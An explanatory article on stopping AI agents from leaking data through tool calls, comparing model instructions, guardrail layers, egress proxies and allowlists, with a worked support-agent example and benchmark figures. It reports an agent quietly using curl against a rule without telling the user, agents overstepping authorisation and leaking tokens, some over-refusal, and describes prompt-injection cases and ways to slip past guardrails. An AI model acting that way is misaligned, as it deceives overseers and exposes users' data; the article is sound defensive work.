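# Where to check an AI agent's tool calls before data leaves the trust boundary

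## How does an agent's data cross the trust boundary, and where can it be checked?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks each step of a task and carries it out by calling tools, which are software that can read a file, search a database, send an email or fetch a web page. Companies use agents to answer customers, file bug reports, schedule meetings and run code. Most of this work requires private data, and most requires a way to reach the outside world, so an agent that looks up a customer's order can also send the customer's home address to a stranger. It may do so by mistake, or because someone has planted text in an email or web page to steer it.

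The operator, the person or company that runs the agent, can try to stop data from leaving the trust boundary at four points. The first is a rule in the model's instructions. The second is a guardrail layer, software outside the model that receives each call and allows, changes, holds or refuses it before it runs. The third, further out, is an egress proxy, a server that all outbound network traffic must pass through and that can inspect or refuse that traffic. The operator can also keep an allowlist of permitted destinations and refuse everything else. Each of these works on different information because of how a call travels from the model to the network.

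### The agent loop

A model only produces output. It "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works* in Anthropic's Claude developer documentation. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that contains the tool's name and a set of arguments, such as the recipient, subject and body of an email. The operator's software runs these calls in a loop.

1. The software sends the model the user's message, along with a list of the available tools and the arguments each one takes.
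2. The model replies with one or more tool calls and stops.
3. The software runs each call and collects the result.
4. The software sends the model the whole conversation again, with the calls and their results added at the end.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model replies without a tool call or stops for some other reason, such as a limit on length.

Between steps 2 and 3 the call is only data, and no email has been sent. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) calls a request in this state a "candidate action", which a monitor can still block before it has any effect outside.

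The model's context (the text it takes in before producing its next output) also grows with every round. After ten rounds, the context contains the operator's instructions, the user's request, the customer's record and the text of every email and page the agent has opened.

Calls to some tools skip step 3 on the operator's side. Anthropic runs web search, web fetch and code execution on its own servers, and information about such a call usually reaches the operator's software only after the call has finished.

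### The trust boundary and its sinks

The trust boundary separates the systems whose handling of the data the operator controls or accepts from everything else. It depends on the operator's decisions rather than physical location. For example, a shop that sends customer records to a model provider under contract has accepted how that provider handles them, so the provider is inside the boundary.

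A single website can have parts on both sides of the trust boundary. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes, includes a task in which an agent copies build settings from a private code repository to a public one. The settings files contain deployment tokens and internal server addresses. In another task, an agent passes a customer's request to two partner firms. One must not receive the customer's identity or payment method, and the other must not receive the contract terms or payment status. So whether a transfer is approved depends on the combination of data and recipient.

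A sink is any tool or channel through which data can cross the boundary. The term comes from an established method of security analysis. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies this method to agents, explaining that an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Email is an obvious sink. Web fetching is a less obvious one. To read a page, the tool must send a request, which carries whatever text the URL contains. Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) counts any tool that can make a web request as a possible way for data to leave, even if it only loads an image or offers the user a link to click.

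A leak is any unapproved movement of data across the boundary. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) counts a private value as disclosed externally once the agent copies it into a tool call. Strictly, the data doesn't leave until software runs the call, and the paper's guard works between those two steps. The operator can't control the data after it leaves. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking agents' traffic at the edge of the enterprise, but concedes that this design gives no control over what an external service does with data it has received.

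### Leaks by accident and leaks by attack

An agent can leak data by accident when a tool accepts more than it needs. Fu and Fu cite a count by Shayesteh and Wilson, who found that 36.9% of 2,344 specifications for tools in OpenAI's GPT ecosystem had at least one loosely constrained free-text field, with a name like "notes" or "context". If the model puts a customer's phone number in such a field, the call is still valid and the task still succeeds.

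Baek and colleagues sort the failures that happen without an attacker into five kinds. An agent may mishandle data that is sensitive in any context, such as a password. It may send harmless-looking information to the wrong audience, break an explicit sharing rule, or pass on more than the task needs. Finally, it may open records the task doesn't call for, which is not yet a leak but puts more private data into the context, where a later call can include it. In one of their scenarios, an assistant has to email a meeting recap to everyone who attended, and the notes include an internal reminder to consider suing one of the companies represented there.

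Attackers cause leaks through prompt injection, in which the agent reads material containing text that the model treats as an instruction. Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. The Economist, as quoted by Willison, credits him and others with coining the name independently in the summer of 2022. Prompt injection works because the operator's instructions, the user's request and the text of a stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text), and models cannot reliably tell which instructions carry authority. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user directly tricks a model into saying something its maker forbids.

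An injected instruction can look like ordinary text. OpenAI reproduces an email that reads like a routine follow-up on a company restructuring. Its action items include a note that the reader's assistant has full authorization to retrieve employee profiles and should submit a name and address to a "compliance validation system". When such text leads an agent to send data out, the leak is called exfiltration.

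An agent is open to this attack when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Whoever controls the untrusted content can then tell the agent to fetch the data and send it. Many useful agents meet all three conditions in normal use. A support agent, for example, reads customer records, answers by email and accepts email from anyone.

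An accidental leak requires only private data and a way out, because nobody has to plant malicious instructions. Cutting an agent off from strangers' emails and web pages therefore blocks the attacker but does not stop the agent from sending data to a mistyped address. Restricting the way out works against both. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, argues that it is also by far the easiest of the three conditions to restrict without making the system much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting, restricts it by limiting outbound requests. A support agent still has to answer its customers, though, so its operator can narrow the way out but not close it, and has to decide for each call what data may leave.

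### Four calls by a support agent

Suppose an online furniture shop runs a support agent, and a customer named Ines Marlow writes that her table arrived with a broken leg. The agent has opened her record, which contains her name, home address, phone number and order history. The agent also has an API key, a secret string that lets any software or person that has it issue refunds through the shop's payment service. That afternoon, the agent makes four tool calls.

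- (A) It emails Marlow's record to the courier's claims desk. The recipient's address has one letter wrong, and the message lands in a stranger's mailbox.
- (B) It fetches a page from a delivery-lookup site, with Marlow's home address in the query, the part of a URL after the question mark. Whoever runs the site now has the address.
- (C) It uploads a photograph of the damage to the manufacturer's public issue tracker. The picture shows only a table, but the file's name is `ines-marlow-broken-leg.jpg`, and anyone who visits the tracker can read it.
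- (D) A refund fails, and the agent runs a shell command, a text command to the operating system, that posts a log file to an outside debugging service. The log contains the API key. The command mentions only the file.

Each of these calls can be an honest mistake. In Baek and colleagues' terms, call A is a disclosure to the wrong recipient, call C exposes internal information to the public, and call D gives away a credential. Each can also result from an attack. For example, a help page on the refund error could advise any "automated assistant" to post its log to a certain address for diagnosis, and call D would look the same.

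### From the model to the network

Call B begins in the model's context, which includes the operator's instructions. An instruction such as "never put customer data in a URL" is the earliest check, and if it works, it does so before the call exists. The model then outputs the call, which consists of the tool's name, `fetch_url`, and one argument, the URL containing the address.

The shop's software now has the call, and a guardrail layer can read it. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, supports such a layer through its PreToolUse hook. The operator registers a script or a web service, and Anthropic's documentation specifies that Claude Code sends it every tool call before the call runs, except the call that ends a conversation. This includes calls to MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, and often make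 their own network connections. The hook receives the tool's name, its arguments and the location of the conversation transcript, and it can allow the call, block it or modify its input. The operator can use the hook to run a deterministic check, which is a rule in code that always gives the same verdict on the same input, or a model-based check, in which a language model or classifier judges the call and so sometimes makes mistakes.

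If the guardrail lets call B through, the fetching tool runs and tries to connect to the lookup site. An egress proxy can check that connection. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox, or restricted environment, in which a process can reach the internet only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and limits which domains the process may contact. The proxy receives the site's hostname, but the rest of the URL, including Marlow's address, is encrypted with TLS, the protocol that secures web pages. Anthropic notes that the proxy built into Claude Code does not decrypt it. To read the contents, an operator needs TLS inspection, in which a proxy decrypts outbound traffic before passing it on.

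An allowlist can sit at several points along this route. A proxy can check the hostname against it, a guardrail can check the domain of a URL or email address, and a tool's developers can build a list into the tool itself. Wherever it sits, an allowlist restricts only where data may go, not what the data contains.

The other calls leave by somewhat different routes. An email tool usually sends its message through the shop's mail provider, so call A connects to a familiar host, and the mistyped recipient is inside the encrypted request. If call C's issue-tracker tool is an MCP server on someone else's machine, the upload starts from that machine, not from the shop's network. In call D, the guardrail receives the text of the command, but the key doesn't appear until the shell opens the log.

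Where a check runs determines which of five things it can read: the intent (what the user asked for and why), the call's arguments, the history of what the agent has read and done, the destination, and the bytes that go out.

| Place | Intent | Arguments | History | Destination | Bytes sent | Can the agent go around it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's instructions | Yes, as far as the conversation states it | Yes, as the model writes them | Yes, whatever is still in the context | As written in the call | No | Yes: the model has to apply the rule to itself |
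| Guardrail layer | Only if it also receives the conversation | Yes | Only if the software passes it on or stores it | As written in the call | No | Not for calls that pass through it; yes, through tools that run elsewhere |
| Egress proxy | No | Only those in the request, and only with TLS inspection | Earlier connections only | Yes, the host contacted | Only with TLS inspection | Only by a network path that avoids the proxy |
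| Allowlist | No | Only the one that names the destination | No | Yes | No | Same as for the component that applies it |

The table has a column for history because a call's name and arguments do not always show whether it is a leak. In an example from Palumbo and colleagues, an email that draws only on a public document is harmless, but one that draws on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file is not. To tell them apart, the guardrail needs some record of what the agent has read, such as taint labels, which are marks that stay with data as the agent reuses it.

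Tran and colleagues object to relying on an agent to enforce its own limits because "the enforcer and the constrained party are the same." They also take a principle from earlier work on network security, that a policy holds only if all traffic passes through the point that enforces it. According to Anthropic, the operating-system sandbox in Claude Code covers shell commands and the processes they start, but file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it. With that sandbox alone, the proxy would handle the log in call D but would never receive the upload in call C if an MCP server made it.

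## How far can instructions to the model be relied on to stop a leak?

The furniture shop can add a line to its agent's instructions, such as "never send customer data outside the company". A language model produces its output one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. The instruction makes the tokens of a forbidden call less likely but still possible, and no software then checks the call against the rule. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes every defence that works through the model, including training, as shaping what an agent tends to do without limiting what it is able to do.

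The model also has to work out when the rule applies. A support agent can't obey it literally, because the courier needs the customer's address. Call A, the email to the courier, looks like a legitimate exception, and nothing in the context marks the mistyped letter as wrong. Call D posts a log that the model hasn't opened, so a rule against sending credentials doesn't obviously cover it. The rule is more likely to stop calls B and C, because the model itself writes the home address into the URL and the customer's name is visible in the filename.

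### Accidental leaks

Written rules reduce accidental leaks, but the size of the reduction varies widely. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) tested five models on 60 office tasks in which a well-meaning user asks for something that company policy forbids. In one task, the user wants everything in an onboarding folder shared with a new engineer, but the folder contains a headcount-planning document that only HR and managers may read. Without any policy in the prompt, the agents committed a violation in 286 of 300 runs (95.3%). General rules in the prompt cut this to 122 runs (40.7%). With these rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still broke policy in 15 of its 60 runs and GPT-5.4 nano in 51, though Wu and Gong caution against ranking models on so few cases.

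Many of the remaining failures happen because the model lacks facts it needs to follow the instructions. Wu and Gong removed every label from the files and contacts, so a model could be told to keep HR documents within HR but have no way to identify them. Call A is similar.

Models also break rules when a single call is enough to show the violation. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 on such policies, including a limit on transfers and a ban on opening other people's records. Without the policy in its prompt, the agent carried out a forbidden call in 98.5% of the episodes designed to produce one. With the policy, it did so in 14.8%, and in 13.2% on a separate group of scenarios. It also refused about 9% of permitted requests, up from none. A second model wrote the requests to get a forbidden call through, so the violation rates describe a persistent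 user better than an innocent mistake. The policies were synthetic, and several concerned dates or amounts of money rather than private data.

The same instructions can even increase violations. *SOCpilot* (2026), an evaluation of language models that help respond to security incidents, ran 200 incidents with and without a written policy. The policy slightly lowered the share of runs with a violation for GPT-5.2 but raised it sharply for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that did best with written rules in Wu and Gong's test. An operator who has tested a rule on one model and one kind of task therefore knows little about how it will work on another.

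A model can also answer questions about a rule correctly and still break it. In *Privacy in Action* (2025), GPT-4o, given a prompt that stressed privacy, answered about 98% of test questions about privacy correctly but leaked private information in about 33% of its actions. GPT-4o is an old model, but greater capability doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,410 dialogues between pairs of agents and found that more capable models leaked more. Leakage also rose up to threefold as conversations went from one turn to six, so a rule that holds in a one-message test may fail in a longer conversation.

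A model can break an instruction even when no attacker is involved. Claude Opus 5 was told not to fetch web pages with shell commands. According to its system card, Anthropic's report on the model's test results, Opus 5 used curl, a command-line program that makes web requests, when the permitted tool couldn't open a page. In its written reasoning, it cited the rule, argued that a literal reading would be absurd and settled on a narrower one. It did not tell the user. Anthropic saw attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, which could still mean almost 100 in a million.

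Agents used by Anthropic's engineers have leaked data while trying to help. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists one that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another that tried to share a script through a public GitHub page to get help with debugging, much as in call D. Auto mode has a separate model, a classifier, judge an agent's riskier actions before they run. Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real "overeager" actions, meaning ones that go beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly lie between 9% and 30%. The cases include deletions and other damage as well as leaks. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, the classifier missed 5.7%.

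Auto mode is a model-based check outside the agent, so the 83% doesn't measure how well an agent follows instructions. But its classifier also works from written rules, and it has a similar weakness. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the prompt, but every version it tried did more harm than good. The misses now affect many more people because Anthropic has made auto mode the default for everyone on several subscription plans who hadn't chosen another setting (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

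### Steered leaks

In a prompt injection attack, the operator's rule and the attacker's text are in the same context, and the model may follow either. Plausible wording helps the attacker. In *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), agents built on all the model families tested followed harmful instructions in ordinary-looking documentation without checking the intent behind them. The help page could trigger call D in the same way. General instructions to be careful don't prevent leaks either. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025), one agent was told to maintain the "highest privacy standards" while another tried to obtain private information from it, and every model tested leaked some.

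Most of the protection comes from training models to ignore commands in the material they read. According to OpenAI, most known attempts to make ChatGPT pass on private information fail because the trained model refuses. The restructuring email that OpenAI published was an exception and worked in 50% of tests.

Anthropic's May 2026 figures measure this trained resistance, not the effect of an operator's rule. On the Agent Red Teaming benchmark (ART), run by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time within 100 attempts. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the benchmark has 19 scenarios and tests only instructions hidden in outside content. Gray Swan took the attacks from a competition among expert testers and kept those that had worked on several models. Anthropic's May article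 calls the 100 attempts adaptive, but testers had built up these attacks against earlier models, and the system card puts tests with attackers who adjust to the target in a separate category. Anthropic also acknowledges in the card that recent models have largely saturated the benchmark.

### What repeated attempts add up to

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1% and n = 100, this gives 9.5%, well above the 5–6% that Gray Swan measured. Rounding may account for some of the difference, because a true rate of 0.06% would also round to 0.1% and give 5.8%. Rounding can't explain the gaps in other tests, such as the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and those in the Opus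 4.8 system card for coding tasks in which Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, refines its attacks over 200 attempts.

| Test | Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Gray Swan, as quoted by Schneier on Security | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Shade, coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.7, with thinking, without added safeguards | 2.34% | 200 | 99% | 60.0% |

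The formula overestimates the success rate over repeated attempts because the attempts share a target. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and an attack that has failed on a hard one will probably fail there again. Suppose that 18 of ART's 19 scenarios were immune and attacks on the remaining one succeeded 1.9% of the time. The average for a single attempt would still be 0.1%. After 100 attempts, the attacker would have an 85% chance of success in the weak scenario and none in the others, which averages 4.5%. An attacker who learns from each failure raises the success rate, but in the Shade test it still fell short of the formula's estimate.

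These rates apply to attacks, not to tool calls. If the shop's agent makes 5,000 calls and reads hostile text before 100 of them, it has faced 100 attacks. At 0.1%, the shop should expect an average of one leak per thousand attacks of this kind, whether or not the attempts are independent. If they are dependent, there are likely to be long quiet periods, followed by a run of leaks once somebody finds wording that works. Anthropic points out that a single malicious text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. If one leak would be a disaster, the 5–6% figure is more useful because it estimates the chance that an attacker with 100 tries succeeds at least once. It isn't an upper limit, since attacks succeeded against the same model in 60% of Shade's scenarios.

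Other tests give a similar range for a single attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The attackers could see the whole conversation, which most real attackers can't. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed into the chat but on 3.77% of those hidden in outside content.

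Resistance to prompt injection is improving quickly, at least in Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks in Gray Swan's general test succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In a test of 129 browser scenarios, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 when there were safeguards around the model. Without those safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time, down from 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

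### When the user makes the request

Training a model to resist instructions in outside text doesn't help when the harmful request comes from the user. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Along with routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Claude completed the transfer in 24 of 25 repetitions of the prompt.

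The attack succeeded 96% of the time, against 0.1% on ART, and the main difference is that the instruction came from the user. Models judge what is legitimate by what the user asks for, so a request the user types gives them no reason for suspicion. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same list of steps would have followed it too. A written rule against sending credentials would give the model a reason to refuse, but Shang and colleagues' agent had a written policy too, and when the user asked for a forbidden action, it complied with the user about one time in seven. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's surroundings would have prevented the leak, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

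### Why keep the instruction

An instruction is a few lines in a context that the model reads anyway, so it needs no extra component that must be maintained or could go offline. It does lengthen the context and lead the model to wrongly refuse some permitted requests.

Instructions also act at the point where the most information about the task is available. The model has the customer's message and the record in its context, so it can work out that the courier needs the address and that the courier's claims desk doesn't need the order history. It can also change a call instead of refusing it. If a rule tells the agent to remove customers' names from filenames before uploading, it can rename the photograph in call C and still file the report. Following that rule doesn't require information about which documents are restricted, the kind of fact that Wu and Gong's models lacked.

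Instructions also leave fewer bad calls for later checks to catch. At the rates Shang and colleagues measured, a thousand requests for forbidden actions would lead to about 148 forbidden calls with the policy in the prompt and 985 without it. They also trained a separate guard model that let through only 8.2% of such attacks, but they tested it on calls from an agent that had never received the policy. Multiplying the two rates would suggest that about 1.2% of attacks get past both the instruction and the guard. That would be right only if the calls that get past the instruction were no harder for the guard to recognise than the rest, and an ambiguous request could easily mislead both the agent and the guard.

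## What can a guardrail that reads each tool call's arguments catch?

A guardrail can stop a forbidden call even if the model has ignored its instructions, but it has to recognise that the call is forbidden from the arguments and any records the operator connects to the guardrail. The arguments contain the customer's address and name in calls B and C, but they don't contain the API key in call D.

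### From call to verdict

Some agents have no built-in place for such a check, so the operator has to add one. According to a 2026 Microsoft post about its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, the Model Context Protocol defines how an agent finds and calls tools but provides no point at which software applies a policy before a call runs. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a guardrail that adds this point by patching the software library through which the agent contacts its model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the patched library forwards the call to a separate server and suspends the agent until the server answers.

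The guardrail first checks the call against the tool's schema, which defines the arguments the tool takes and their types. It can refuse a call that names an unknown tool, omits a required field or puts text where a number belongs. Whoever runs a tool server can change a tool, including its schema, after the operator has approved it. A guardrail in *Causality Laundering* (2026) therefore stores a fingerprint of each tool's schema when the agent first uses the tool, and refuses later calls if the fingerprint no longer matches.

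Next, the guardrail collects the text in the arguments and converts it to a standard form, because the same value can be written in many ways. Text can be buried in nested lists and objects, so Yuan and colleagues' server searches 32 levels down and flags the call as suspicious if it has to stop before reaching the end. If Marlow lives at 14 Alder Row, the URL in call B contains `14%20Alder%20Row`, and searching for the address as the shop's database stores it finds nothing. The guardrail has to keep decoding the URL until the text stops changing, because someone may have encoded it twice. If it also ignores capitals and treats punctuation as spaces, `ines-marlow` will match "Ines Marlow".

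An attacker can still pick an encoding that the guardrail doesn't undo, such as writing the address backwards. The guardrail and the tool may also decode the same string differently, so the guardrail checks one value and the tool uses another.

The guardrail then applies its rules and returns a verdict. It can allow the call, redact it by removing or replacing part of an argument, hold it until a person decides, or refuse it.

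### A policy for the furniture shop

The shop could write this policy for its support agent:

```
for each tool call:
    if the tool is unknown or the arguments don't fit its schema: REFUSE

    text     = all text in the arguments, decoded and normalised
    customer = the record for this ticket, read from the shop's database

    1. text contains something in the format of an API key or password:
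           REFUSE
    2. tool is send_email, and the recipient is neither the customer
       nor in the shop's contacts:
           HOLD
    3. tool is send_email, and the recipient is not the customer:
           REDACT the customer's phone number and order history
    4. tool is fetch_url, and the URL contains the customer's name,
       address, phone number or email:
           REFUSE
    5. tool is upload_file, the destination is public, and the filename
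       contains the customer's name:
           REDACT by replacing the filename with the ticket number
    6. tool is run_shell, and the command contains an outside address:
           HOLD

    no rule matches: ALLOW
    several match: make every redaction, then return the strictest verdict
```

Rule 1 resembles a rule in *Causality Laundering*. The guardrail in that paper also rejects any path to certain protected files and, to prevent bulk copying, any text argument longer than 10,000 characters. The last line follows Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), a design from *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026). In OBPE, the strictest applicable verdict takes effect, and a held call keeps its redactions.

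| Call | What the policy does | A similar call that it allows |
|---|---|---|
| A, email to a mistyped address | Rule 3 removes the phone number and order history, and rule 2 holds the email | An email to a real contact that describes Marlow's past orders in the agent's own words |
| B, address in a URL | Rule 4 refuses the call | The same URL with the address written backwards |
| C, name in a filename | Rule 5 renames the file and the upload goes ahead | A photograph in which the delivery label is readable |
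| D, log containing an API key | Rule 6 holds the command | The same command saved in a script, which the agent then runs by name |

The email in call A would have the same content if the address were correct, so no rule about content could catch the typo. The policy catches it only because the shop keeps a list of contacts. In call D, the policy refers the upload to a person without detecting the key, and that person will approve the upload unless they open the log and recognise the key.

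The policy can also block legitimate calls. Marlow is both a surname and a town in England, so if rule 4 matched surnames alone, the agent couldn't look up a delivery depot there while working on this ticket.

### Deterministic rules and model-based checks

Every rule in the shop's policy is deterministic, so the shop can test the policy on old calls and expect the same verdicts if those calls recur. Deterministic rules work best when they check for something exact, such as the format of an API key or an address in the database. They can also examine the structure of code. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), an agent writes its own checks, one of which parses Python code into a syntax tree to look for signs of an attack.

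A deterministic rule makes the same mistake every time the same case comes up. Yuan and colleagues' guardrail uses 22 text patterns, and it wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database queries with an "or" condition that resembled a known attack. The guardrail also blocked all 48 test attacks, but these came from documented techniques, and only two were attempts to send data out. A check that caught half of such attempts would have a one in four chance of stopping both.

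A model-based check can handle questions that the shop can't write as a rule, such as whether the courier's claims desk needs to know what else Marlow has bought, or whether "the customer on Alder Row with the new baby" identifies her. But it can also get simple facts wrong. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge calls made by customer-service agents and compared its verdicts with those of their own rule-based checker. The two disagreed on 77 of 159 calls. Yu and colleagues checked the recorded data and found that the model had made a factual error in 30 of these cases, including four in which it ruled that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. Another 43 disagreements were about how to interpret the policy, such as whether one "yes" from a customer covers several changes. In three cases, the rule-based checker had missed a violation.

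Attackers can also try to persuade a model-based check, since it reads text they may have written. The check's quality also depends on which model the operator can afford to run. Yu and colleagues built a check in which a model reads the whole conversation before each change to the data. Agents with this check completed about as many tasks as agents with deterministic rules. But when the check used a locally run model, agents had an estimated 16% chance of completing a task five times out of five, compared with 32% with the rules.

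### Turning a written policy into rules

Most companies already have written policies, and a language model can help turn them into code before the agent is deployed. In NOMOS, a system by Yu and colleagues, a model reads the policy and proposes rules, choosing each condition from a fixed list that a person prepared. It does this five times, and the system keeps only the rules that most runs produce. Software then checks whether each rule can work with the available tools.

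That check was necessary. One retail policy told the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never have used any of them. In a test without any of the software checks, eight of 14 airline rules and three of five retail rules couldn't function.

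A rule can run as written and still misstate the policy. The sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that also refused cabin upgrades, which the airline's policy permits. Software can't detect this kind of error from the rule and the tool descriptions alone, so Yu and colleagues replay each set of rules over recorded conversations and look for rules that would have blocked much successful work. In a trial on telecom conversations, this exposed a rule that would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The furniture shop could test its own policy the same way, using last month's calls.

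In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) also used a model to draft rules but had people review and correct them. They wrote the rules in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved that the guardrail's verdicts always match the rules' formal meaning. The proof doesn't show that the rules match what the company wanted, and Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that it wouldn't catch a missing rule.

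### Facts the agent can't supply

Many rules depend on facts outside the call, such as whether the customer has agreed to a refund. If the guardrail relied on the agent's claims about these facts, an attacker could plant a note saying "the customer has approved", and the agent might repeat it. NOMOS takes facts only from tool results and user messages. LeanGuard reads the company's database directly, and accepts a customer's confirmation only once and only for the exact action the customer approved. Both systems refuse an action that requires confirmation if none is recorded.

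The shop's policy uses the same principle when it reads the customer's record from the database instead of relying on the agent to identify the customer. This protection depends on the database being trustworthy. Yu and colleagues point out that their banking rules allow payments to anyone in the account's transaction history, so an attacker could get onto that list by sending the victim a small payment. They didn't test this attack.

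### What the results measure

The evaluations of both systems mainly used τ²-bench, a set of simulated conversations in which customers ask airline, retail and telecom agents to change bookings, orders or accounts under a written policy. In NOMOS's tests, the airline agent broke the policy in 66.3% of the calls that changed data without a guardrail, and in 2.6% with it. In retail, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Yu and colleagues measured these rates with a separate set of handwritten rules, so the results didn't depend on which violations the guardrail could detect. The airline agent made about a third as many changes with the guardrail as without, but it completed at least as many tasks.

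LeanGuard's main result is that agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the guardrail and none with it. The 33 calls came from 28 of roughly 1,400 conversations with five small and mid-sized models. The zero is less informative than it looks because the guardrail enforced the same rules that defined a forbidden call. Sankar and colleagues also had a language model judge the conversations against the full written policy, and it found violations in 9.7% of conversations without the guardrail and in 5.6% or 6.5% with it, depending on how much the guardrail told the agent about each refusal. Some of the remaining violations were mistakes by the judge, and others involved parts of the policy that the rules didn't cover.

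These violations are mostly business errors, not leaks. NOMOS most often refused a call because the customer hadn't confirmed a change, which accounted for 61% of refusals in the airline tests and 84% in retail. In LeanGuard's results, the closest thing to a privacy violation was a call involving an order or account that didn't belong to the customer, which made up 268 of the 1,702 blocked calls. The tests are good evidence that code can enforce rules about exact values, such as who owns an order, but they don't measure whether a guardrail can find a home address in the text of an email.

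Yu and colleagues' prompt injection tests are more relevant to data leaks. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, and wrote the security policies themselves because the benchmark has none. The guardrail cut the attack success rate in the banking tests from 46.5% to 0%. One attack tried to send the user's private data in the memo of a $0 payment. The guardrail refused the payment because the recipient was unknown, without checking the memo. If the recipient had been in the transaction history, the data would have gone through. In a travel test, an agent emailed the user's passport and credit card numbers to an address the user had mentioned. The guardrail allowed the email because its rule only checked whether the user had mentioned the address.

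Rules about who named a destination can also block most of an agent's work. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, NOMOS allowed the agent to fetch a web page or message a channel only if the user had named it. This stopped every attack, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, because many of them involve following a link that a colleague has posted. The furniture shop would have the same problem, because Marlow never mentions the courier's claims desk. Such a rule would block call A even if the agent had typed the address correctly.

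LeanGuard's prompt injection tests show a similar tradeoff. Attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded 57.9% of the time without the guardrail and 5.9% with it, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In these tests, the agent had permission to read data but not to change it. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes, the guardrail cut the attack success rate from 55.1% to 2.4% with no loss of ordinary work.

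### Checking what comes back

OBPE also checks what a tool returns to the agent. It sits between the agent and a system such as a customer database, and holds the system's password so that the agent doesn't have to. OBPE permits, holds or denies each request and can narrow it, for example to a single project. Before the model reads the response, OBPE can remove whole records, delete fields or mask sensitive text. The data owner sets the limits, and the agent's developer can tighten but not loosen them.

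OBPE would help the furniture shop with call A. If it removes Marlow's order history from the record, the agent can't include that history in an email, however it words the message. Rule 3 has to detect the same information in text the agent has written.

Millstone and colleagues tested OBPE with four models on 71 tasks, using imitations of Jira, which tracks projects, and ServiceNow, which handles IT requests. All the agents were given written rules about handling data. Security failures occurred in 57.6% of runs without OBPE and 0.2% with it. But they counted a failure whenever protected data reached the model, which happened in 52.1% of runs without OBPE. If the model provider is inside the trust boundary, that isn't yet a leak. Two other results are more relevant. Protected values appeared word for word in the agent's final answer in 3.7% of runs without OBPE and 0.2% with it, and forbidden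 changes to the data fell from 5.5% to none.

Agents completed 60.9% of tasks with OBPE, compared with 79.1% without it. The gap doesn't show how often OBPE would get in the way of normal work, because the researchers chose tasks in which the policy should usually intervene. Only five of the 71 tasks called for OBPE to let a request through unchanged, and 12 called for it to hold or deny one.

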